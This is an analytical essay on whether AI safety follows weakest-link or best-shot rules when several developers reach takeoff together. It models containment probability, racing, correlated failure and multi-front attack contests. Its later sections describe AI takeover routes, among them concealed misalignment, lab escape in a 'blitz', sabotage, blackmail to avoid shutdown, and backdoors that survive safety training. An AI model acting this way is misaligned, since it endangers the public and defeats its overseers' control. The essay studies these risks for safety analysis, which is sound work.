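# Weakest-link and best-shot safety when several AI systems take off in parallel

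## The question and the public-goods rules behind it

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are building AI systems that do a growing share of the research behind their successors. Two or more of them may largely automate AI research within weeks or months of each other. Each would then have a very powerful system that might or might not do what its developers intend. Weakest-link and best-shot safety are two opposed accounts of what would follow. On the weakest-link account, everyone is only as safe as the least safe system, because one dangerous system can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. On the best-shot account, everyone is as safe as the safest system, because one trustworthy system of sufficient power can protect everybody. Both names come from economics, where they describe how people's separate efforts combine into something they all share.

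Each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong if safety follows the weakest-link rule, but another chance of a protector if it follows the best-shot rule.

### Takeoff and misalignment

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems improve quickly because they do much of the research that improves them. A system that writes code and runs experiments reduces the time needed to build its successor, which does the same for the next system. Progress speeds up as long as research speed grows faster than the difficulty of each further improvement.

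It is hard to tell whether that loop is already running. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that gathers measurements of AI progress, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The AI systems were assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

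The six forecasters of the AI Futures Project put METR's estimate into their model, and all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman pointed out that a single jump in speed fits the data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the pace stays doubled, 2027 would bring two years of progress at the old rate, while the loop in the AI Futures model would bring four or five.

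OpenAI is in a similar position to Anthropic. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company has rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A parallel takeoff would occur if both companies went on to full takeoffs that overlapped in time, so that neither system was alone at the frontier for long.

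A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would act against people to reach them. A well-aligned system reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend, and continues to do so once it is powerful. A system that faithfully serves someone who stole it is therefore not well-aligned. Many possible systems fall in between, such as one that botches its instructions but would not act against people. The danger is that misaligned and well-aligned systems may behave much the same while they are weak, so a developer could enter a takeoff without knowing which it has built.

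### How close the leading developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient measure of the gap between developers. The research organization Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, one point is roughly equivalent to just under four weeks of progress.

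As of November 2026, the two leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Neither did Epoch's own office work to the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI released Astra eight days later, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

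The gap in capabilities may differ from the eight days between releases, and the models that led before these two give a better idea of its size. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two points correspond to about seven weeks. On software engineering alone, however, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. That is arguably the more relevant measure for a takeoff, so it was unclear which company was ahead in the sense that matters.

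Globaia gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, apparently eight points above GPT-6 Astra, or more than half a year of progress at the older rate. The size of that gain is uncertain because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. The gain may be a one-off or the start of faster progress.

Single models usually lead only briefly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Globaia counts 12 times that the record has passed from one company to another since GPT-4. A company can lead for longer than any of its models does. In Epoch's list of record scores, OpenAI held the top from 16 April to 18 November 2025, lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days, and then held it again until Claude Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026. During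 that last stretch, Anthropic's new models came out between one month and three and a half months behind the record, assuming the index rises 14 points a year. A "near-tie" can therefore mean a gap of anywhere from a few weeks to a few months.

The group behind the leaders is larger, and its members change position. In July 2026 the best models from Google, Meta and xAI all scored around 154 on Epoch's list, about seven months behind the record of 162.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later led a rival ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra then entered the same index in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

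An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, alter it or strip out its safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. The first model of any kind to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. That puts the open-weight lag at a bit over four months, though each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch also found that Chinese models in general, open or closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and mid-2026, with a range of four to 14 months. Theft could shorten that gap. AI Futures thinks China would probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and could follow within a few months.

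All these figures are limited because they describe released models, while a takeoff would happen first inside a company, with models that outsiders have never tested. A developer that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than any public index would show, or further behind if its rivals did the same. A short lag also doesn't guarantee similar capability. If the pace of progress doubles, a two-month lag means twice as large a gap in capability as before.

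### Three ways to add up a public good

Safety from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the standard two-part test in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The good must be non-rivalrous, so that one party's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, so that nobody can shut others out. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease pass both parts. Ocean fish stocks fail the first, because once one fleet catches a fish, others can't catch it. Satellite networks fail the second, because the operator can refuse to serve people who don't pay.

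Blomquist and colleagues note that many of the means to AI safety, such as computing power and specialized talent, are both rivalrous and excludable, and that a state may prefer to keep a safety technique to itself when the technique also makes systems more capable. But the outcome, a world in which no AI system causes a global catastrophe, benefits everyone, including developers who did nothing to bring it about. This is one reason companies tend to spend too little on safety.

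An aggregation rule is a function that turns the separate contributions of a group's members into the amount of a public good that everyone gets. For a long time economists took this amount to be the sum of the contributions, which is reasonable enough for many goods. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other rules, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied all three to computer security.

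Hirshleifer's example for the minimum is a low, flat island where each resident owns a wedge of land running down to the shore and decides how high to build the dyke along their own stretch of coast. When a storm comes, the sea enters at the lowest point and floods the whole island, however high the other dykes are. Under this weakest-link rule, everyone's safety equals that of the least safe contributor.

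He illustrated the maximum with missile defense. A ring of batteries surrounds a city, and all of them fire at a single incoming nuclear missile. One hit saves everyone, and a second adds nothing. Only the best shot matters, so under this best-shot rule everyone's safety equals that of the safest contributor.

Varian illustrates all three rules with a walled city. If the citizens build one wall and its strength depends on the total number of bricks, their efforts add up. If the wall's height varies and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, only the minimum height matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest one matters. He adds that many real systems combine these rules, which may also apply to AI.

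For four developers with hypothetical safety levels of 9, 8, 8 and 3, overall safety is 28 under the sum rule, 3 under the minimum and 9 under the maximum. Improving the most careful developer from 9 to 10 raises the maximum but not the minimum, while improving the least careful from 3 to 5 raises the minimum but not the maximum. Under the sum rule, a one-point improvement counts the same whichever developer makes it. Adding a fifth developer could lower the minimum or raise the maximum, but could not do the opposite to either.

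Applied to AI, the two rules become factual claims. The weakest-link claim is that one misaligned and dangerously capable system from any developer can cause a catastrophe that well-aligned systems cannot prevent, however many there are and however good they are. The best-shot claim is that one sufficiently capable well-aligned system can find misaligned systems, block what they attempt and repair the damage fast enough to keep everyone safe.

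The two claims agree about many possible futures. If every system is well-aligned, the minimum and the maximum are both high. If every system is misaligned, both are low and there is no well-aligned system to provide protection. The claims disagree only about mixed cases like the one above, where three developers have succeeded and one has failed (if a system needs a level of 5 to count as well-aligned). The outcome in these cases depends on the containment probability, d, which is the chance that the well-aligned systems present stop the misaligned ones before catastrophe. The weakest-link claim implies that d is close to 0 and the best-shot claim implies that it is close to 1, but it could be anywhere in between.

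### A low dyke does not fight back

The dyke analogy makes the minimum rule look inevitable because dykes are passive, which AI systems are not. A misaligned system might conceal its misalignment until it had copied itself beyond its developer's reach, or break into a rival's computers and tamper with the system there. That would be worse than the minimum rule implies, since the weak link would be damaging the strong ones.

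The island's other residents are passive too, but in this respect the comparison may overstate the danger. Once the storm arrives, they can only watch, whereas well-aligned systems could look for the intruder, patch the software it is trying to exploit, and warn the people it is trying to deceive. If they do these things well enough, the world is safer than its least safe system would suggest.

The missile example has the opposite fault. A missile follows its path and does not shoot at the batteries, whereas a misaligned system might well attack the defenders before it did anything else, and it might get more than one try.

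Varian closes his article with some notes on adversaries, in which a defender and an attacker each choose how much effort to make. The chance that the defended system survives depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side has a ratio between the cost of its effort and what it gains by winning. When the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. When the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. Survival therefore depends on each side's costs and potential gains, rather than on the lowest or highest effort.

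Varian assumes that each extra unit of the defender's margin adds less safety than the one before. Each unit the attacker removes therefore does more harm than the last, so if a modest attack is worthwhile, a larger one is better still. The attacker's best choice is to do nothing or use everything it has, so the steady, measured pressure in Varian's second case does not really follow from his assumption. For AI, this all-or-nothing pattern is more worrying than steady pressure, because a system that stays quiet until it attacks at full force gives its neighbors little warning.

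The contest also depends on how powerful each system is, which the example of 9, 8, 8 and 3 leaves out. A dyke has one relevant number, its height, but an AI system has at least two, its safety and its power. The developer at level 3 might be tied for the lead or seven months behind, and the list of safety levels would be the same. A misaligned system that trails three well-aligned ones by seven months may be a nuisance, but if it leads them, it may decide the outcome. We therefore need to analyse the contest to determine whether the minimum or the maximum is the better guide.

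The outcome of that contest depends on several facts about the world. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending when both sides have similar resources. If one engineered pathogen can outrun every countermeasure, three good systems may be no better than none. Another is the lag between one developer's system reaching a capability and the next developer's system reaching it. A long enough lag could let the first system take control outright. Everyone's safety would then equal the winner's, and any of the four developers could be the winner (a winner-take-all rule). Correlated failure, which is misalignment that tends to appear in several systems together because they share methods, data or weights, would make mixed cases rarer and could leave no protector at all. Well-aligned systems also need permission to act, since a system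 that does what its overseers intend will not go after a rival's rogue system unless they tell it to. Finally, misaligned systems may join forces against people, or bargain with the well-aligned systems instead of fighting them.

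## How the odds change with the number of systems

Suppose n developers each come out of a takeoff with one system. The systems are similarly powerful, and each has the same chance p of being well-aligned. For simplicity, we count any system that isn't well-aligned as misaligned. We also assume the systems are independent, meaning that how one turned out doesn't change the odds for the others. Independence is probably a bad assumption, but it makes it easy to see how much the odds of safety can differ between the weakest-link and best-shot rules.

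Under the weakest-link rule, everyone is safe only if all n systems are well-aligned, which has a chance of pⁿ. Under the best-shot rule, a catastrophe requires every system to be misaligned, which has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of safety is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under the winner-take-all rule, only the system that gains control matters. It is as likely to be well-aligned as any other, so the chance of safety is p however many systems there are.

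It may also take several well-aligned systems to restrain a misaligned one. Everyone is then safe if at least k of the n systems are well-aligned. The chance that exactly i systems are well-aligned is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i systems out of n. The chance of safety is the sum of these chances for every i from k to n. The weakest-link rule is the case where k = n, and the best-shot rule is the case where k = 1.

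With four systems, the chances of safety are as follows.

| Chance that each system is well-aligned (p) | Weakest link (all four needed) | At least three needed | Winner-take-all | Best shot (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.948 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.1 | 0.344 |

Four developers who each have a 90% chance of success face about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe under the weakest-link rule and a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the best-shot rule. For the overall chance of safety to be 90%, each would need a success rate of 97.4% if all four have to succeed, but only 44% if one success is enough.

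In the column for three out of four, four systems are safer than one at p = 0.9 but more dangerous at p = 0.5, and the two are equally safe at about p = 0.77. If safety requires most systems to be well-aligned, having more of them helps when developers are good at alignment and hurts when they are bad at it.

### When a second system helps

The weakest-link column corresponds to a containment probability d of 0 and the best-shot column to a d of 1, but d can also lie in between. With two systems, the chance that both are well-aligned is p², and the chance that exactly one is well-aligned is 2p(1 − p), because either of them could be the misaligned one. Everyone is safe if both are well-aligned, and also in a fraction d of the mixed cases:

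chance of safety = p² + 2p(1 − p)d

A single system would give a chance of p. Subtracting p and simplifying shows how much the second system changes the odds:

change = p(1 − p)(2d − 1)

Since p(1 − p) is positive for any p between 0 and 1, only d determines whether the change is good or bad. **A second system of equal quality helps exactly when d exceeds 1/2.** This result follows algebraically from the assumptions above and is only as reliable as they are. It is not a published finding.

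Whether a second system makes catastrophe less likely doesn't depend on how good developers are at alignment (p), because the second system matters only if it turns out differently from the first. If the first is misaligned and the second is aligned, the second rescues everyone with probability d. If the first is aligned and the second is misaligned, the second causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − d. These two cases are equally likely, so adding a second system reduces the risk only if d is greater than 1/2.

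How much a second system changes the odds depends on p. At p = 0.8, it raises the chance of safety from 80% to 86.4% if d is 0.7, and lowers it to 73.6% if d is 0.3. At p = 0.99, neither value of d would change the odds by more than half a percentage point. Under the winner-take-all rule, if two equally matched systems fight for control and one of them must win, d is 1/2 and the second system makes no difference to the odds.

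In practice, d may depend on which system came first. Suppose a well-aligned leader stops a misaligned latecomer 90% of the time, while a well-aligned latecomer stops a misaligned leader only 20% of the time. A second system then helps if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.1. At p = 0.8 the gain is 1.6 percentage points. How long the lag must be to produce such a difference depends on the contest between the systems.

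The newcomer may be more or less careful than the incumbent. If its chance of being well-aligned is q, adding it improves the odds when d exceeds p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]. When p is 0.8, a newcomer with q = 0.9 helps if d is above 0.31, while one with q = 0.5 helps only if d is above 0.8. A careless developer can therefore still improve the odds, but only if containment nearly always works.

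### Racing lowers everyone's odds

The analysis so far has assumed that a competitor's arrival leaves p unchanged. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers why p might change. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Competing projects have a reason to move fast and neglect safety. They also find it harder to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, which is when safety work would be especially valuable.

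If the arrival of a second developer lowers p from 0.8 to 0.7 for both, the chance of safety becomes 0.49 + 0.42d, which is higher than the original 0.8 only if d exceeds about 0.74. If racing lowers p to 0.6, d has to exceed about 0.92. If p is below about 0.55, even perfect containment can't make up for the loss, because both systems are misaligned too often.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how far racing could lower p when the winner takes all. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its system is safe equals its level of care. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams.

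When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's level of care depends on g, its lead in skill over the runner-up, and e, the enmity between the teams. If the leader chooses a level of care s, the runner-up can accept defeat and expect a payoff of s(1 − e), or reduce its own care to just under s − g, win the race and expect a payoff of about s − g. Accepting defeat is better only if s is no more than g/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as g/e (or completely careful, if g/e is above 1) without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. With complete enmity (e = 1), the winning system has a 20% chance of being safe if the lead is 0.2, and no chance if the two teams are tied.

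Extra teams tend to make this worse because they narrow the skill gap between the best two. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1) with n teams. With complete enmity, the average chance of a safe winner then falls from a third with two teams to a fifth with four. The winner-take-all column in the table stays at p only if competition does not affect p, which is not the case in this model.

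Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a concern for AI because public benchmarks give every developer a fair idea of its position.

The model's results are bleak partly because of the assumption that care always slows development and never wins customers. Forethought points out that competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Regulation could also reduce racing. If a competitor's arrival raised p from 0.8 to 0.85 instead of lowering it, a second system would help whenever d exceeded about 0.30. Changing p by a few percentage points in either direction therefore changes the break-even value of d substantially, and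 nobody has measured how competition affects p.

### Drawing from the urn

Critics of having many projects sometimes compare AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are well-aligned systems and some are misaligned, and each new project is another draw. If 5% of the balls are misaligned, one draw has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, four draws have a 19% chance of producing at least one, and ten have a 40% chance. On this view, developers should increase the proportion of good balls, draw as few as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use any well-aligned system they find for alignment research before anyone draws again.

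This differs from the argument about racing. Racing would lower the proportion of good balls and might make people draw faster, but more projects mean more draws even if nobody hurries. It also differs from the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each take a risky action alone and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. The curse depends on people disagreeing about the risk, whereas the total risk from the urn grows with each draw even if everyone agrees that the risk per draw is 5%.

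By itself, though, the urn gives only the chance that at least one system is misaligned. That equals the chance of catastrophe only if d is close to zero. The critics explicitly assume that it is, because they think destroying humanity or taking control from it is easier than protecting it when the two sides have similar resources. On that view, drawing a good ball three months before a bad one adds little safety.

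Defenders of several projects reply that each additional project is also another attempt at alignment. They would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The five projects are safer if two well-aligned systems can contain three misaligned ones more than 40% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the five projects because it guarantees them two successes. If each of the five independently had a 40% chance, there would be an 8% chance that none succeeded.

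Even if every project's system is well aligned, a thief who steals a model's weights could retrain the system or direct it to harmful ends. A thief might have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three projects, because it has to divide its effort. The chance that at least one theft succeeds then rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be no worse than one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%.

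A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project* similarly wrote that overall security "ends up being that of the weakest link". If anything, this understates the problem, because the three projects in the example are equally secure and the chance of a theft somewhere is still more than twice the chance at any one of them. But these numbers hold only if the attempts are independent. A thief who fails against one project for lack of some essential skill will probably fail against the other two as well.

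Forethought also doubts that a single project would be that much harder to steal from. Such a project could attract earlier and more determined attacks, and if large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

### A tenth of a large population

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that many systems are safer than one, using a thought experiment in which each new AGI has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of superintelligences survives instead, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, by the law of large numbers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be better off with this friendly minority than with a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, partly because a minority can gain influence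 by joining coalitions, as small states often do.

Suppose that d, the chance that the well-aligned systems contain the rest, always equals the fraction of systems that are well-aligned, so that two out of five would succeed 40% of the time. On average that fraction is p, so the chance of safety is p for any number of systems, as in the winner-take-all case. Large numbers help only if a friendly minority protects people more often than its size would suggest. In the thought experiment, a friendly tenth would have to succeed more than a tenth of the time.

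That seems plausible if the misaligned systems disagree with each other and need allies, but much less so if any one of them can release a pathogen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become the "civilian casualty" of a long war among AI systems, even when many of the systems are friendly. They call their preference for many systems tentative and accept that a high enough probability of persistent conflict could make the one-time gamble safer.

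The thought experiment also requires more systems than the AI industry is likely to produce. At p = 0.1, the chance that no system is well aligned is 66% with four systems and 35% with ten. It would take 22 independent systems to have a 90% chance of at least one well-aligned system. A developer can run a million copies of its model, but they count as one draw here because they all have the same training.

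The best number of systems may be somewhere between one and many. Suppose p is 0.8 and d is 0.7 in every mixed case, with no racing.

| Number of systems | Chance of safety |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.798 |
| 6 | 0.779 |

Two systems are safest, and five are slightly less safe than one. The second system provides a useful backup, but as more are added, it becomes very unlikely that all of them are well-aligned, so safety depends almost entirely on containment. With enough systems, the chance of safety approaches d. Holding d fixed is probably too pessimistic, because five good systems should contain one bad system more easily than one good system could contain five bad ones. Still, one can consistently believe that two projects are safer than either one or six.

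A different commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* thought that the number of projects might not matter. If the step from human-level to superhuman AI is small, the winner-take-all rule applies, so the first project to get there decides the outcome and only its quality matters.

### Systems that fail together

All of these calculations assume that the systems are independent. Now suppose instead that there is a probability c that they share one fate, so that they are either all well-aligned (with chance p) or all misaligned. With probability 1 − c, they are independent as before. The chances of safety become:

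weakest link = cp + (1 − c)pⁿ

best shot = cp + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Both formulas include the term cp, so the gap between the two rules is multiplied by 1 − c. With four systems at p = 0.9, the weakest-link chance is 66% and the best-shot chance is 99.99% when c is 0. They are 78% and 95% when c is 0.5, and 88% and 91% when c is 0.9. When c is 1, both chances equal p, the same as for a single system.

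Correlated failure therefore improves the odds of safety under the weakest-link rule, where any failure is fatal, and worsens them under the best-shot rule, where a careful developer can protect everyone from a careless one. It is safer for all developers to use whichever method works best if the weakest-link rule holds, but for the careful and careless developers to use different methods if the best-shot rule does.

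With two equally good systems, correlation leaves the break-even value of d at 1/2 and only reduces how much the second system helps or hurts. When racing also lowers p, correlation raises the break-even value. In the earlier example, where competition lowered p from 0.8 to 0.7, a second system helped if d exceeded 0.74. If there is also a 50% chance that the two systems share one fate, d has to exceed 0.98. Racing still lowers p by the same amount, but half the time the second system provides no protection that the first didn't.

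We have good reason to expect c to be high. Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced AI systems will probably all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. Training a powerful system costs far more than running it, so most people will use copies of a few systems instead of training their own. Developers who do train their own will tend to imitate whatever has already worked. If Hubinger is right, mixed cases will be rare, and we will be able to infer a lot about the other systems' alignment from that of the first.

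His argument is more convincing for the general approach to building a system than for the details that might matter for alignment. Companies can copy a rival's general approach from its publications and products, but they may not be able to see how the rival chose its training data or what it fixed before release. A method that makes systems more capable may also spread faster than one that makes them safer.

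Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine a related problem, whether different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to keep a system safe if it works. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

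Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities that takes a system beyond the range in which a technique works, or developers' unwillingness to accept the extra cost or lower performance that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, but differ enough to make some research directions more valuable than others. Their analysis was theoretical and considered layers of protection on a single system. But a sudden jump in capabilities could also defeat the protections on two companies' systems, even if the companies had trained those systems quite differently.

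Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a "backdoor", a bad behavior that it shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. One of them was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behavior. As Dung and Mai note, many developers now use RLHF by default, so a flaw that survives it in one company's model could survive it in another's.

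They advise that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a somewhat more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. Whether the same advice applies to whole developers depends on d. Suppose one developer's method works with probability 0.8. If a second developer copies it, and the two always succeed or fail together, the chance of safety stays at 0.8. If the second developer instead uses an independent method that works with probability 0.5, the chance of safety is 0.9 under the best-shot rule but 0.4 under the weakest-link rule. The independent method is the better choice only if d is above 0.8.

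### What shared errors can tell us

Nobody has measured c, and it is hard to see how anyone could before powerful misaligned systems exist. Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, which is easier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

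Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both papers cover models well behind those of late 2026, and the trend may not have continued.

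These results make complete independence hard to believe. Competing companies that keep their methods secret still produce models with many of the same blind spots. Overlapping training data is a likely reason, and it could also give several systems the same undesirable goals or habits.

But the 60% figure is not an estimate of c. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, a false claim is widespread online, or the answer key is wrong. These causes have little to do with a system's goals. Misalignment may come mainly from later stages of training, where companies reward models for completing tasks and where their methods could differ more than their data do. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry but have different goals, or make different mistakes even though both have learned to deceive the people who grade their work.

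Shared errors affect d more directly. If a company uses a well-aligned model to check another model, the checker may miss exactly the problems that the other model fails to notice or has learned to hide. In related work, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers favored models similar to themselves. A well-aligned system might therefore be a worse guard than its general ability would suggest, even if its goals are entirely independent of the other system's goals.

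A better way to test c would be to give systems from several developers the same alignment tests and check whether they fail the same ones more often than their overall failure rates predict. This would still miss the most dangerous case, because a misaligned system that knew it was being tested might pass every test.

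## Why one misaligned system might be enough

People who think a single misaligned system could be fatal put the containment probability, d, close to zero, usually because one successful attack anywhere is enough to defeat the defender.

Suppose the well-aligned systems have 50 targets to defend, such as power grids, banks, hospitals and other developers' data centers. A misaligned system attacks all of them, and each defense independently holds with probability 0.99. The chance that all 50 hold is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so at least one fails about two times in five, even though each defense fails only 1% of the time. For a 90% chance that all 50 hold, each defense could fail only about once in 475 attacks.

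This calculation assumes that the fronts are independent. If one well-aligned system guards them all, their defenses will tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall chance will be closer to 0.99. The calculation also makes the much bigger assumption that every breach is a catastrophe.

### A contest on many fronts

Fixed probabilities don't account for both sides choosing how hard to fight. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a contest in which a defender must win on every front and an attacker needs to win on only one. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the same model and proved that it has only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

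Both sides commit resources to all n fronts without seeing each other's choices. The defender's chance of holding a front is its share of the resources spent there, so three units against one give it a 75% chance. Neither side gets its resources back. The defender wins a prize worth V if it holds every front, and the attacker wins a prize worth W if it breaks through anywhere.

If the defender's prize, V, is at least (n − 1) times the attacker's prize, W, the defender always fights. Each side divides its spending equally among the fronts, and their spending is in the same ratio as their prizes. The chance that all n fronts hold is [V/(V + W)]ⁿ. With four fronts and a prize five times as large as the attacker's, the defender outspends the attacker five to one on every front but wins only 48% of the time.

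If V is smaller than that, the defender fights with probability V/[(n − 1)W] and otherwise surrenders every front without spending anything. With four fronts, V = 200 and W = 80, the defender fights with probability 5/6. When it fights, it spends about 15.8 on each front and the attacker spends about 5.3, so the defender holds all four with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Its expected winnings are then about 63, the same as its total spending, so it does no better by fighting than by surrendering. Including the times the defender surrenders, the attacker wins about 74% of the time.

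With 50 fronts, the defender is certain to fight only if its prize is at least 49 times the attacker's. If the prizes are equal, the defender fights about 2% of the time. Clark and Konrad found that a large number of fronts reduces the defender's payoff to zero, even if it has an advantage on each front.

The surrenders are the least realistic part of the model when survival is at stake, because people would not accept extinction to save the resources needed to fight. But a defender with a limited budget has a similar problem, since every new front leaves less for the others. If the defender spread its budget evenly over 50 fronts and an attacker with the same budget put everything into one, the attacker would break through 98% of the time.

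Real attackers may well concentrate this way. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play the game with four targets. In theory the attackers should have attacked all four, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time they attacked at most one. The researchers suggest this came naturally to the students because one success was enough to win. A defender who can't tell which target the attacker will choose still has to guard them all.

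But the game ends after one round, so nobody can repair a breached front, send help from a quiet one, or strike back at the attacker. Well-aligned systems could do all three if the first breach left them time.

### Which fronts could be fatal

How much of this applies to AI depends on how a takeover could happen. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes two routes to takeover.

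In the slower scenario, developers deploy a system without realizing it is misaligned. It does its job well, hides its goals, and becomes embedded in the economy and perhaps in government or the armed forces. It eventually gains control of factories or robots. Once it is strong enough, it attacks suddenly, aiming to disable human resistance before people can organize.

The faster route, which Barten and Martin call a "blitz", starts inside the laboratory. The system may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a person at long-term planning. It escapes and attacks whatever is already vulnerable, using sabotage and blackmail to create enough chaos that it can survive and gather resources.

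Barten and Martin give several reasons why even a calculating system might attempt a blitz instead of waiting for better odds. It may expect its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, in which case a small chance of success is better than none. It may want something well short of world domination, or it may overestimate its chances. Defenders would have little warning of a blitz, but they would face a weaker opponent than in the slow takeover.

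Barten and Martin then propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in even one domain where winning is sufficient for a takeover. For example, a perfect firewall would not stop an attack with a pathogen.

This is a theorem only in a loose sense, because the words "sufficient for a takeover" already contain the conclusion. The substantive question is whether any such domains exist, and how many. Losing a bank to hackers, for example, would not be enough. If only two of the 50 fronts in the earlier example could each allow a takeover on their own, the chance that both hold is 98%, compared with 61% for all 50. The other 48 still matter because an attacker could combine several smaller victories, but the attacker would then have to succeed more than once.

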